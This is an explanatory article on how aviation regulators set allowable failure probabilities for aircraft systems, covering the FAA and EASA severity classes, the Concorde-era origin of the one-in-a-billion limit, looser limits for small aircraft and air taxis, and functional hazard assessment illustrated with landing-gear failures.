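# Allowable failure probabilities in aircraft: why a failure that prevents landing must be far rarer than a failed indicator light

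## What the rules require of aircraft systems

Before a new aircraft design can enter service, a government regulator must examine and certify it. Regulators accept that parts fail on every aircraft, but they require a failure to be rarer the more harm it would do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both grade failures this way for large transport aircraft, which include airliners.

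Under the FAA's guidance, an advisory lamp in the cockpit may fail about once in a thousand flight hours. A loss of all control on approach may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a limit a million times stricter. The limits differ because one failure is far more dangerous than the other. If the lamp burns out during cruise, the pilots need only find the same information on another display and report the lamp to the mechanics after landing. If they lose all control a few hundred feet above the ground, the aircraft will almost certainly crash, and many of the people on board will die.

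### Failures, errors and flight hours

The current American definitions come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular, or guidance document, on how a manufacturer can show that a design meets a rule. A *failure* is an occurrence after which a component no longer works as intended. This includes malfunction as well as loss of function, so an altimeter that shows the wrong height has failed, as has a blank one. An *error* is a wrong action by a pilot or mechanic, or a mistake in a system's requirements, design or construction. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures. The distinction matters because engineers can measure how often a valve sticks but have no comparable way to measure how often a programmer's mistake will cause a failure.

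The probability limits apply to *failure conditions*, which are states of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors. Engineers judge each condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it, taking into account the phase of flight, the weather and outside events such as bird strikes. A broken pump may contribute to several failure conditions, and a condition such as the loss of all hydraulic power may have many causes. The reliability a pump needs therefore depends on what its failure could lead to.

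A *flight hour* is one hour of operation by one aircraft, so a thousand aircraft that each fly for an hour add up to a thousand flight hours. The limits use an average over all of them:

average probability per flight hour = expected occurrences in the life of all aircraft of a type ÷ total operating hours of all aircraft of that type

Engineers usually calculate the probability that a failure condition occurs during a typical flight, then divide it by the flight's length in hours. A probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ on a four-hour flight gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If a failure condition can arise only in one phase, such as the approach, the FAA does not let a manufacturer average its probability over the whole flight. The limit then applies to each flight as if it had lasted one hour.

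### The five severity classes

The circular sorts failure conditions into five severity classes and gives each class an allowed probability, once in words and once in numbers.

| Severity class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on passengers, cabin crew and others | Effect on the pilots | Allowed probability in words | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety or operation | Inconvenience | None | No requirement | No requirement |
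| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or capability | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or capability | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort, or significantly more work | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin or capability | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | Distress or overload, so that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks fully | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
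| Catastrophic | Normally the loss of the aircraft | Multiple deaths | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

Suppose an aircraft type has 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours before it retires, for a total of 60 million flight hours. A failure condition at the minor limit would occur about 60 times on each aircraft, which fits the definition of "probable" as expected at least once in each aircraft's life. At the major limit it would occur about 600 times in the whole fleet, and many aircraft would never experience it. This fits "remote", which means not expected on every aircraft, but several times among a number of them. At the hazardous limit it would occur about six times in the whole fleet, consistent with the "few times" in the definition of "extremely remote". At the catastrophic limit the expected number is 0.06, so the failure condition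 would most likely never occur. This fits "extremely improbable", which means not expected in the entire life of all aircraft of the type.

For minor failure conditions, the FAA gives 10⁻³ only as a reference value and requires no calculation. It considers that current transport aircraft meet this figure through ordinary industry practice, so the manufacturer need only show that the system cannot disturb other functions. The limits for the stricter classes are stated as "on the order of" a value, so a calculated result may be up to twice the limit for a major failure condition and up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. A result of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can therefore still count as extremely improbable. The FAA allows this margin because data on component failure rates are seldom precise enough to justify a stricter cutoff. It may accept a larger factor at the low end of the probability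 scale, case by case, but it also expects manufacturers to treat the uncertainty conservatively.

The boundary between hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions depends on how many people would die, but the rules don't set an exact number. The circular defines "multiple" deaths as two or more, yet a hazardous failure condition may kill a "relatively small number" of people other than the pilots. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal that led to the present rule, would have removed the overlap by interpreting "small number" as one. Airbus, Boeing and other companies called this too restrictive, while Canada's regulator wanted an even stricter rule under which any death would make a failure condition catastrophic. In the final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA rejected the Canadian request and withdrew its own interpretation. Manufacturers have long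 interpreted the phrase differently depending on aircraft size, the number of people on board and fleet size, and the FAA will continue to accept this. A failure condition that would kill two passengers therefore fits the wording of both classes, and the choice between them changes the allowed probability by a factor of a hundred.

The seriousness of a failed light depends on what the light is for. The FAA names position lights, the coloured lights on the outside of an aircraft, as required equipment that may have only minor failure conditions. Losing a warning light can be more serious. Engineers call any light, message or sound that alerts the crew to a failure an *annunciation*, and the FAA treats the loss of one as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The limit for a major failure is 10⁻⁵. If a system's failure would be catastrophic when the crew did not know about it, the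 combination of the failed system and the failed warning must be extremely improbable.

### Binding rule and advisory guidance

The legally binding part of this is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). The version that the FAA adopted in 2024 requires each catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable, each hazardous one extremely remote, and each major one remote. A new section, 25.4, defines these terms in words similar to the descriptions of fleet life above, and the powers of ten appear only in the circular. The rule lists no probability requirement for minor failure conditions, so the figure of one in a thousand for a failed lamp is not law, and manufacturers don't have to prove that they meet it.

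The circular has no legal force, and manufacturers may propose another way to show that they comply. Its uses of the word "must" bind only manufacturers who have chosen the circular's method. Even then, the FAA may ask for more evidence if it learns that the method would not lead to compliance in a particular case. Meeting the numerical guidelines provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies. For catastrophic failure conditions, the FAA generally considers a calculation on its own too uncertain and expects engineering judgment alongside it.

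The probability requirements do not cover some equipment, such as emergency lighting. Its failure matters in an evacuation, and evacuations differ so much that the FAA could not define scenarios in which a manufacturer could calculate the risk. The FAA relies on required design features and specific reliability demonstrations for such equipment. Jammed flight controls have a separate rule because the probability of a jam is impractical to determine.

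### What changed in 2024

The FAA published the current text of section 25.1309 in Amendment 25-152 on 27 August 2024, and it took effect on 26 September. The previous version had kept the same basic structure of two probability levels since 1970. A failure condition that would "prevent the continued safe flight and landing" of the aircraft had to be extremely improbable. Any other failure condition that reduced the ability of the aircraft or its crew to cope with adverse conditions had to be improbable.

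The FAA's 1988 circular *System Design and Analysis*, since replaced by the 2024 edition, defined "continued safe flight and landing" as the pilots' ability to keep the aircraft under control and land it at a suitable airport, using emergency procedures if necessary but without exceptional skill or strength. The circular classified any failure condition that would prevent this as catastrophic. The definition allowed for some damage to the aircraft.

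The new rule defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Boeing and two trade associations asked the FAA to include the older phrase, "prevents continued safe flight and landing", in the definition as well. The FAA put it in the circular instead, because it considered the phrase guidance on how to apply the definition. A failure condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing is therefore still normally catastrophic, unless a more specific circular provides otherwise. The phrase also remains binding in section 25.671, the separate rule for flight controls, and the FAA regards the two requirements as functionally equivalent. As worded, the new definition also covers a failure that kills several passengers on an aircraft that then lands normally, whereas the 1988 circular listed adverse effects on occupants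 among the more severe major failure conditions.

The amendment also added the hazardous class to the rule. Under the old text, as the FAA explained in its proposal, "improbable" covered everything from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This range included both failure conditions that merely made the pilots much busier and those that overwhelmed them. The 1988 circular called for smaller probabilities in the more severe cases, but the rule did not distinguish between them. The new text divides the range at 10⁻⁷, allowing major failure conditions above that probability and hazardous ones only below it. Manufacturers had used this division for more than a decade, because the FAA had accepted a draft circular containing it as providing an equivalent level of safety. For most new designs, the amendment therefore made existing practice a legal requirement. It also restored to section 25.1309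 a ban on catastrophic failure conditions that result from a single failure.

The requirements for latent failures, which occur without anyone noticing or any warning, are newer. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a control valve of a thrust reverser, a device that slows the aircraft after landing by directing engine thrust forward. Combined with a short circuit during the flight, this deployed the reverser in the air, and 223 people died. The average risk over all flights is a poor measure of the risk to an aircraft that takes off with a latent failure like this, when one more failure can cause a disaster.

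For a catastrophic failure condition that results from two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight, the FAA now requires three things of the manufacturer:

- It must show that further fault tolerance is impractical.
- Once a latent failure is present, the remaining probability of the catastrophe must be remote.
- The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with any one active failure must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

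The 1-in-1,000 limit is in the binding text itself. It applies to the probability that the latent failure is present, and is unrelated to the limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour for minor failure conditions. The agency first proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to almost every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. After the avionics maker Garmin and others objected, the agency moved that broader use into the circular as one acceptable method among several.

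A main reason for the changes was to align the American rules with Europe's. A manufacturer that wants to sell an aircraft in both the United States and Europe needs approval from both regulators, and any difference between their rules can mean a second set of analyses. EASA's first standard for large aircraft, issued in October 2003, already included the revised version of section 25.1309 that a joint working group had recommended. EASA added the criteria for latent failures in January 2020. Almost all the organisations that commented on the American proposal asked for a closer match, and the FAA rewrote several paragraphs to provide one. Some differences remain. For example, the American rule exempts flight control jams from all the probability requirements of section 25.1309, while the European rule exempts them only from the ban on catastrophic single failures. The FAA expects no difference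 in the resulting level of safety.

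## Where the one-in-a-billion figure comes from and why the limits are graded

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour dates from the certification of Concorde. British officials started from the accident record of the time, took the share caused by aircraft systems, and divided it among the failure conditions, whose number they had to guess. The FAA still uses the resulting limit.

### The Concorde calculation

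Early airworthiness rules mostly prescribed particular design features. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets to stop the chain jamming. Such rules worked while most systems were self-contained and one could fail without stopping the others. They worked badly for the automatic landing systems of the early 1960s, which had so many connections to other equipment that their safety was no longer obvious. Regulators began to specify how safe a system had to be and left its designers to prove it by analysis and tests. Concorde's systems were also highly complex, which made a general safety target more urgent.

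The British aviation authority took its target from accident statistics, as the FAA recounts in a historical appendix to its 2024 circular. The authority put the rate of severe accidents from all causes at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. It reasoned that systems on the new aircraft should cause severe accidents no more often than that:

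10⁻⁶ severe accidents per flight hour × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

Besides this total, the Concorde standard gave numerical limits for the less severe classes but none for an individual catastrophic failure condition, because designers had to ensure that no single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure was.

During certification, the authority found checking the total onerous and somewhat impractical, as the Joint Aviation Authorities, the group of European regulators that preceded EASA, explained in their counterpart to the FAA's 1988 circular. Engineers cannot tell whether an aircraft meets the total until they have analysed all its systems together. A team designing the brakes, for example, could not know whether its work was good enough until the autopilot and hydraulics teams had finished theirs.

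The British authority solved this by assuming that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and by giving each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ per flight hour ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each

The authority took this last step in the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, the national rules into which it carried over the Concorde standard. Each team now had a limit it could check on its own. However, a part whose failure alone could destroy the aircraft was still forbidden, even if its maker could show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹.

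A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far longer than any test or human lifetime. Vincent points out that a person who lives to 100 lives for about 876,000 hours. Even the older rate of one severe accident per million hours is therefore roughly one in a lifetime spent entirely in the air.

Sources disagree about the accident rate that regulators started from. Vincent puts the worldwide rate in the 1970s at roughly four accidents per million hours, of which systems caused a tenth, or four per ten million hours. By his figures, the target of one per ten million was a fourfold improvement, whereas by the FAA's account it only kept systems from becoming more dangerous. If regulators had started from Vincent's rate and asked for no improvement, the same division by 100 would have given 4 × 10⁻⁹, so the figure of 10⁻⁹ is at best right to the nearest power of ten.

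### From British requirements to American guidance

The American rule had used the terms "improbable" and "extremely improbable" since 1970, but the FAA first attached numbers to them in *System Design Analysis* (1982). Designers were adding more and more functions whose failure would be catastrophic, and the agency wanted to keep these additions from making catastrophic accidents more likely.

The 1982 circular sorted aircraft functions into three groups. Failures of non-essential functions, such as galleys and cabin lights, could be probable, meaning on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or more. Failure conditions involving essential functions had to be improbable (10⁻⁵ or less). Those involving critical functions, which the aircraft needed for continued safe flight and landing, had to be extremely improbable (10⁻⁹ or less). The FAA described these ranges as goals and let them overlap,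 because probability estimates are inexact.

The FAA expected each manufacturer to agree with it on a suitable probability for failure conditions in the wide middle group, with lower values for more severe effects. The British requirements had divided the same range into major and hazardous conditions. When American and European regulators aligned their guidance in the 1980s, the Europeans kept the hazardous class with its limit of 10⁻⁷, while the FAA only implied an intermediate class of "severe major" conditions. The FAA added the hazardous class to its rule in 2024. The limit for catastrophic conditions stayed at 10⁻⁹ throughout.

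### What the limits mean over the life of a fleet

The earlier fleet example can also show how likely a failure condition is to occur at all. Suppose each of the 1,000 aircraft now flies 75,000 hours, for a total of 7.5 × 10⁷ flight hours. The table shows what to expect from one failure condition in each class if it occurs at the maximum rate its limit allows.

| Severity class | Limit per flight hour | Expected occurrences per aircraft | Expected occurrences in the fleet | Chance of at least one in the fleet |
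|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 75 | 75,000 | Practically certain |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 | 750 | Practically certain |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0075 | 7.5 | More than 99.9% |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 0.000075 | 0.075 | About 7% |

In the last column, occurrences are assumed to be independent, so the chance of none is e⁻ˣ, where x is the expected number in the fleet.

These results, like those in the earlier example, agree with the verbal terms in the current rule. About 47% of the aircraft would never experience even the major condition, although it would occur hundreds of times across the fleet.

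The Joint Aviation Authorities, in their version of the FAA's 1988 guidance, used an earlier definition of an extremely remote failure condition: one unlikely to occur in the life of all aircraft of the type, though still possible. At a probability of 10⁻⁷, that holds only for a fleet of up to about 90 such aircraft. In a fleet of 1,000, the condition would occur seven or eight times. The current definition, which allows "a few times", fits that probability better.

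The limit for catastrophic failures applies to each failure condition separately, so the total risk grows with the number of conditions. If an aircraft type had 100 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its limit, the expected number of catastrophes in 75 million fleet hours would be 7.5, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 1,800. That rate equals the British target of one per ten million hours. At the accident rate from which the British authority began, the same fleet would have 75 severe accidents from all causes. An aircraft type can therefore still suffer catastrophic system failures even if each failure condition is "extremely improbable".

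The expected count also grows with the size of the fleet. With 10,000 aircraft instead of 1,000, a single catastrophic condition at its limit would have an expected count of 0.75 and a better than even chance of occurring. The FAA acknowledges that, although it intends "extremely improbable" to describe something that will not happen on any transport aircraft under the standard, it certifies one type at a time and can assess only that type's fleet. If 20 types with fleets like the 1,000-aircraft one each had the same condition at its limit, the expected count across all of them would be 1.5.

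### Why the limit falls as the harm grows

The main argument for graded limits rests on expected harm, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do. A failure that kills 100 people once in a billion flight hours has the same expected harm, 10⁻⁷ deaths per flight hour, as one that kills one person once in ten million. Someone who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible has equal reason to work on either.

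If a regulator held every failure to 10⁻⁹, even an indicator lamp would need backups, although pilots can handle a burnt-out lamp by looking at another display. Suppose a lamp fails about once in a thousand hours and mechanics replace any failed lamp before the next one-hour flight. One lamp then leaves the pilots without the indication on about one flight in a thousand, two independent lamps on one in a million, and three on one in a billion. But three lamps also mean three times as many lamp failures, about 225 in an aircraft life of 75,000 hours instead of 75. Mechanics must replace every failed lamp, the aircraft must carry the extra weight on every flight, and the added wiring creates more places where a short circuit can start.

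Added equipment can also create new dangers. In their version of the FAA's 1988 guidance, the Joint Aviation Authorities warned that false alarms can be more hazardous than no warning of a rare failure. The FAA made a similar point in 1982 about optional cockpit displays, such as those for engine performance. Safe flight does not require these displays, but if one misleads the pilots without any sign of a fault, the result may be hazardous.

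Because engineers have limited time and money, they also need to know when to stop improving a part. Suppose that each tenfold cut in probability costs about the same, whichever failure it applies to. This is roughly true of redundancy, since each extra independent channel reduces the probability by a similar factor. A tenfold cut removes nine tenths of the remaining expected harm, so it is worth making only while that harm is large enough to justify the cost. Engineers should therefore stop at the same expected harm for every failure, so a failure that does 100 times the harm should be 100 times rarer.

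In the regulators' guidance the claim is weaker: probability should fall as severity rises. Their limits for airliners drop by a factor of 100 from each class to the next, so expected harm is equal across the classes only if each class does 100 times the harm of the one below. Whether that holds depends on the aircraft. Compare a hazardous condition that kills one passenger with a catastrophic one that kills everyone on board:

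- With 100 people on board, the catastrophe is 100 times as deadly and the limit is 100 times stricter. Equal expected harm explains the step exactly.
- With 10 people on board, the limit is ten times stricter than equal expected harm would require.
- With 400 people on board, the limit is four times looser than equal expected harm would require.

Many people consider one crash with 100 deaths worse than 100 separate accidents with one death each. A regulator who agreed would require the crash to be more than 100 times rarer than a single-death accident. The airliner limits don't consistently follow this pattern. Large and small airliners have the same limit of 10⁻⁹, although a crash of a large one could kill many times more people. Aversion to large accidents could explain why the limit is strict for a failure that kills ten people, but not why it is relatively lenient for one that kills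 400.

Deaths are a poor measure of harm for the lower classes. If the crash of a 100-seat aircraft is the baseline and every class is to carry the same expected harm, a major condition must do as much harm as one hundredth of a death, and a minor one as much as one ten-thousandth. Regulators define these classes in terms of discomfort, workload and safety margins, and don't say how to convert these into deaths.

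For crashes that begin with a lesser failure to stay within 10⁻⁹ per hour, a minor condition at its limit could lead to a crash no more than once in a million occurrences, a major condition once in 10,000, and a hazardous condition once in 100. One in a million is plausible for a failed lamp. One in 100 is harder to believe for a hazardous condition, because the pilots may be too overloaded to do their tasks reliably. If one such emergency in ten ended in a crash, a hazardous condition at its limit would cause crashes ten times as often as the catastrophic limit allows.

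Expected harm is therefore a good reason to set lower probability limits for more severe failures, and it suggests a factor of about 100 between the two most severe classes on a mid-sized airliner. But it does not determine the whole scale. The even steps of 100 are a convention that is easy to apply and lowers the limits at roughly the right rate as severity increases.

### Objections to the count of 100

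The weakest number in the British calculation is the 100 catastrophic failure conditions. Nobody had counted them, and the regulators assumed a round number that made the division easy. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, its systems alone would cause one catastrophe per million hours. The British authority had found that same rate for severe accidents from all causes.

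The number of possible catastrophic conditions has probably grown. The FAA says that designers of later aircraft added more safety-critical functions and made their systems more complex. Because the limit for each condition is fixed, every additional catastrophic condition raises the total probability of catastrophic failure that the rules would tolerate.

The count also depends on how engineers group failures. Vincent observes that few conditions are catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft, such as an unrecoverable loss of control or the loss of all displayed flight information in cloud. An engineer who lists "loss of control" once gives it a single allowance of 10⁻⁹, while one who lists ten separate system failures that would each cause it gives the same aircraft ten such allowances. The British total of 10⁻⁷ would have avoided this problem because it did not depend on the number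 of entries in the list.

The assumption could also err on the safe side. Manufacturers may design for failure probabilities well below the limit, and an aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic conditions at an average probability of 10⁻¹⁰ would still meet the British target. Nobody can say which case applies to a particular aircraft without adding up its failure probabilities.

The FAA replies that the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They help engineers evaluate causes of failure that can be treated statistically, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure condition can occur. The agency has kept the Concorde values because it believes that aircraft built using them, together with fail-safe design and engineering judgment, have proved acceptably safe in service.

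This answers part of the objection. If the FAA does not use 10⁻⁹ to predict accidents, the limit may still be useful even if the count of conditions is wrong, and a good service record is better evidence than a calculation from the 1960s. But that record reflects all the methods used together, so it cannot show how much of the safety came from the numerical limit, or whether 10⁻⁸ with the same design rules would have done as well. A separate difficulty is that it may be impossible to demonstrate a probability as low as 10⁻⁹, especially for software.

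Vincent wants regulators to use the service record more actively. A manufacturer completes its safety assessment before certification, and he notes that no systematic process checks the assumptions over the aircraft's working life. Investigators may reopen an assessment after an accident or incident. Newer aircraft can transmit large amounts of operating data cheaply, so manufacturers could continuously compare assumed failure rates with observed ones. This would help most with component failures, which are frequent enough to count. It would help less with conditions that should never occur in the life of a fleet, because there is almost no data on such a condition until it occurs.

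### Looser limits for smaller aircraft

Regulators also grade limits by type of aircraft. For small aeroplanes, manufacturers can use ASTM's *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* (2021), an industry standard that each national regulator may accept in whole or in part. EASA sets the limits for small aircraft that take off and land vertically, including the electric air taxis now in development, in its *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA* (2024). It puts an aircraft in Category Enhanced if it will fly over congested areas or carry passengers commercially, and otherwise allows Category Basic.

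| Aircraft | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aeroplane, up to 6 passengers, one piston or electric engine | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Small aeroplane, up to 6 passengers, several engines or a turbine | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Small aeroplane, 7 to 9 passengers | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Small aeroplane, 10 to 19 passengers | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Vertical take-off, Basic, up to 1 passenger | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
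| Vertical take-off, Basic, 2 to 6 passengers | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Vertical take-off, Basic, 7 to 9 passengers | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Vertical take-off, Enhanced, any number of passengers | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |

The limit for minor conditions is 10⁻³ in every row, so a lamp may fail as often on a two-seater as on an airliner. Only the limits for more serious failures differ. On the simplest aeroplanes, a catastrophic condition must be 1,000 times rarer than a minor one, compared with a million times on an airliner. Both standards still forbid any single failure that would be catastrophic.

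The limits are looser for small aeroplanes partly because their systems cause a smaller part of the danger. Pilot error causes most of their accidents, as the FAA (1999) noted in its guidance for these aircraft, and affordable equipment such as terrain warnings and weather displays could prevent some of them. A stricter limit would raise the price of this equipment. Owners who then flew without it would avoid a rare equipment failure but lose protection against a more common kind of accident.

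The British method can also produce a looser limit from different starting numbers. A hypothetical class of aeroplane might have one severe accident per 10,000 hours, with a tenth of them caused by systems, and only ten catastrophic failure conditions because its systems are simple. The limit for each condition would then be 10⁻⁴ × 1/10 ÷ 10, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.

For vertical take-off aircraft, EASA varies the definition of a catastrophic failure as well as the limit. In Category Enhanced, a failure is catastrophic if it prevents continued safe flight and landing. In Category Basic, it is catastrophic if it prevents the pilot from making a controlled emergency landing, so a failure that forces the aircraft down in a field need not count. One expected death is enough to make a condition catastrophic in Category Enhanced, whereas the airliner rules can class a condition that kills a small number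 of passengers as only hazardous. A failure that would kill one passenger could therefore have a limit of 10⁻⁷ on an airliner and 10⁻⁹ on an air taxi.

EASA justifies this by the large number of flights it anticipates and by what the public expects of air taxis. It applies the strictest limits to Category Enhanced, regardless of how many people are on board, because these aircraft pose the highest risk to people on the ground or carry paying passengers, according to a statement quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. The trade magazine Vertical defends the limit of 10⁻⁹ with forecasts of ten times as many air taxis as there are commercial aircraft today. If each flew as many hours as an airliner, the same limit would permit ten times as many accidents a year. Keeping the yearly number constant would require a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, so the forecasts support a strict limit but not 10⁻⁹ specifically.

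American guidance divides these aircraft differently. The FAA's July 2025 circular, *Type Certification*, covers battery-powered models with up to six passenger seats and a maximum weight of 12,500 pounds. A manufacturer chooses either "essential" performance or "increased" performance, which requires the aircraft to be more capable, and proposes detailed methods for meeting the safety objectives.

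The limits don't equalize expected harm across aircraft either. Suppose a catastrophic condition kills everyone on board, including one pilot on each of the smaller aircraft. At the Basic limits, a full vertical take-off aircraft with one passenger seat has an expected harm of 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per flight hour from one such condition. With six passenger seats the figure is 7 × 10⁻⁸, and with nine it is 10⁻⁸. For an airliner with 200 people on board, it is 2 × 10⁻⁷ again. Aversion to large accidents could explain why the figure falls among the small aircraft, but not why it is higher for the airliner.

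The allowed risk to each person on board follows a clearer pattern, falling from 10⁻⁷ per hour on the smallest Basic aircraft to 10⁻⁹ on the largest. It is also 10⁻⁹ for air taxis and airliners of every size. Paying passengers therefore get the same protection against each catastrophic failure condition whether the aircraft has four seats or 400, while people who fly privately in very small aircraft may accept a higher risk.

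## Judging how severe a failure is

The allowed probability of a failure depends on the harm it would do, so manufacturers have to judge that harm first. They do this in a *functional hazard assessment*, a systematic review in which engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, work out how each could fail, and give every resulting failure condition a severity class. The FAA expects a manufacturer to carry out this assessment early in a project and update it as the design develops. Engineers can work out what would happen if the wheels did not come down even before they have chosen individual parts such as pumps and switches.

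Mistakes in judging severity carry through to the later stages of the analysis. If engineers class a catastrophic failure condition as major, they will design to a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour instead of 10⁻⁹. Even if they then calculate the probability correctly, they could accept a design in which the failure happens 10,000 times as often as it should.

### The steps of the assessment

Engineers begin with the functions a system must perform. *Integration of the Functional Hazard Assessment for Aircraft Safety and System Analysis* (Iro, 2026) gives a teaching example based on the landing gear of the Bombardier Q400, a regional turboprop. The gear has to extend safely, indicate that it has locked, steer the aircraft and support it on the ground. The failure conditions Iro derives from these functions include gear that does not extend, gear that does not lock, and a false indication that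 the gear has locked.

For each function, the engineers consider complete loss, partial loss and malfunction. Brakes, for example, can fail to slow the aircraft, slow it on one side only, or come on during take-off. The engineers also separate failures the crew knows about from those it doesn't, because a crew that has been warned can prepare.

They then specify the phase of flight. Landing gear that cannot extend does no harm during cruise and becomes dangerous only at landing. Similarly, Iro notes that a gear failure mechanics find during maintenance is less severe than the same failure on landing.

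Next, the engineers judge the effects on the aircraft, the pilots, the passengers and cabin crew, and people nearby, such as mechanics near the wheels. They class each effect separately, and the whole condition normally gets the class of the worst one. If the effects are complex, the FAA may expect tests or simulation to confirm the class.

The severity of a failure depends partly on the circumstances. Smoke in the cockpit, bad weather or a long diversion to another airport would make many failures worse. A second system that still performs the same function, or a crew that recognises the problem and acts on it, would make them less severe. Engineers need to consider such factors in combination only if they expect them to occur together. The FAA lets manufacturers count on crew action in some cases, but not as a substitute for sound design. Manufacturers must also consider what would happen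 if the crew acted late or did nothing.

Finally, the engineers assign the class and check how the failure combines with others. Suppose one hydraulic supply powers both the wheel brakes and the spoilers, the panels on the wings that press the aircraft onto its wheels after landing. Pilots might cope with losing either, but a leak that disables both could send the aircraft off the end of the runway. The FAA warns that conditions classed individually as minor or major can be hazardous or even catastrophic together. It accepts a separate assessment for each system when the systems interact in simple ways. For more integrated designs, it advises engineers to start from the functions of the whole aircraft and look for shared resources.

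### The landing gear as an example

The table applies these steps to five failure conditions on a generic airliner. The classes are illustrative judgements based on the FAA's definitions. A manufacturer would have to justify each class for its own aircraft and might choose a different one.

| Failure condition | Phase | Likely effects | What makes it worse | What eases it | Plausible class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
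| One main leg not extended, crew aware | Landing | The aircraft drops onto a wing or engine as it slows, and may veer off the runway | Crosswind, wet runway, fuel leak | Backup extension system, time to prepare the cabin, fire crews in position | Hazardous |
| All legs not extended, crew aware | Landing | The aircraft slides on its belly, with heavy damage and possible fire | Fuel leak, obstacles near the runway | As above, and a more even slide | Hazardous if the evidence shows that few people would die, otherwise catastrophic |
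| Gear unsafe but shown as safe | Landing | The gear collapses at high speed, with nobody braced for it | Wet runway, obstacles, fuel leak | A second, independent indication | Hazardous or catastrophic |
| Gear safe but its lamp dark | Approach | The pilots break off the approach and check the gear another way | Low fuel, bad weather, other failures | An easy second way to check | Minor with such a check, otherwise major |
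| Braking lost without warning | Landing | The pilots discover the loss after touchdown, and the aircraft may leave the runway | Short or wet runway, steep ground beyond it | Reverse thrust, spoilers, a long runway | Hazardous, or catastrophic if an overrun would kill several people |

Pilots can still control an aircraft whose landing gear will not extend, so the failure is not automatically catastrophic. They can try the backup system, choose a long runway, burn off fuel to reduce the risk of fire, and touch down at close to normal speed. In 2011 a LOT Polish Airlines Boeing 767 landed at Warsaw with all its wheels up, and everyone on board survived. Iro notes that gear has failed to extend and main gear has collapsed on the Q400. Iro lists delays, damage, a risk of injury to passengers and extra work for the crew as possible consequences of gear and hydraulic failures.

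This evidence shows that people can survive such landings, but a failure can be classed as hazardous only if it would cause few deaths. One good outcome cannot establish that for every aircraft and runway. On a propeller aircraft, for instance, a turning blade may hit the ground and break up beside the cabin, a danger jets do not have. A manufacturer therefore needs evidence about its own design, and without it, catastrophic is the safer classification.

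The severity of a brake failure depends heavily on the length of the runway. Suppose an airliner touches down at 70 metres per second (about 250 km/h) with 2,000 metres of runway ahead. If it slows by 3 metres per second every second, it stops after about 820 metres. If the wheel brakes fail and drag and reverse thrust slow it by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2,450 metres to stop, so it runs off the end of the runway at about 110 km/h. With 3,000 metres ahead, it would stop safely. Pilots who know about the failure before landing can choose the longer runway, so the same loss of braking is less severe when they are warned of it.

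A separate rule, section 25.735, covers partial losses of braking. A single failure in the brake system may at most double the stopping distance, to about 1,630 metres in this example. The FAA exempts these single failures from the probability requirements of section 25.1309 because it considers the circumstances too varied for engineers to determine how often such a failure would occur or how it would end. The exemption does not apply if the failure also affects something other than braking, as when a broken hydraulic line disables the spoilers too.

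### When an indicator matters

On the aircraft described here, a green light means that a landing gear leg has locked down. If the bulb burns out, the pilots suspect a problem that does not exist. If the light comes on when the leg has not locked, they land without knowing that it could collapse. Designers make the light signal safety rather than danger so that the most common fault, a dead bulb, leads only to an unnecessary check.

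The FAA presumes that losing a warning is major. This presumption applies to the information the crew loses, and a manufacturer can try to rebut it. For a dark gear lamp, the manufacturer could point to another way of checking the gear. On the Lockheed L-1011, a crew member could look at two rods on the nose gear through an optical sight below the cockpit. On the Douglas DC-8, indicators on top of the wings showed whether the main gear had locked. If such a check is quick and reliable, the dark lamp adds only slightly to the crew's work, which fits the minor class.

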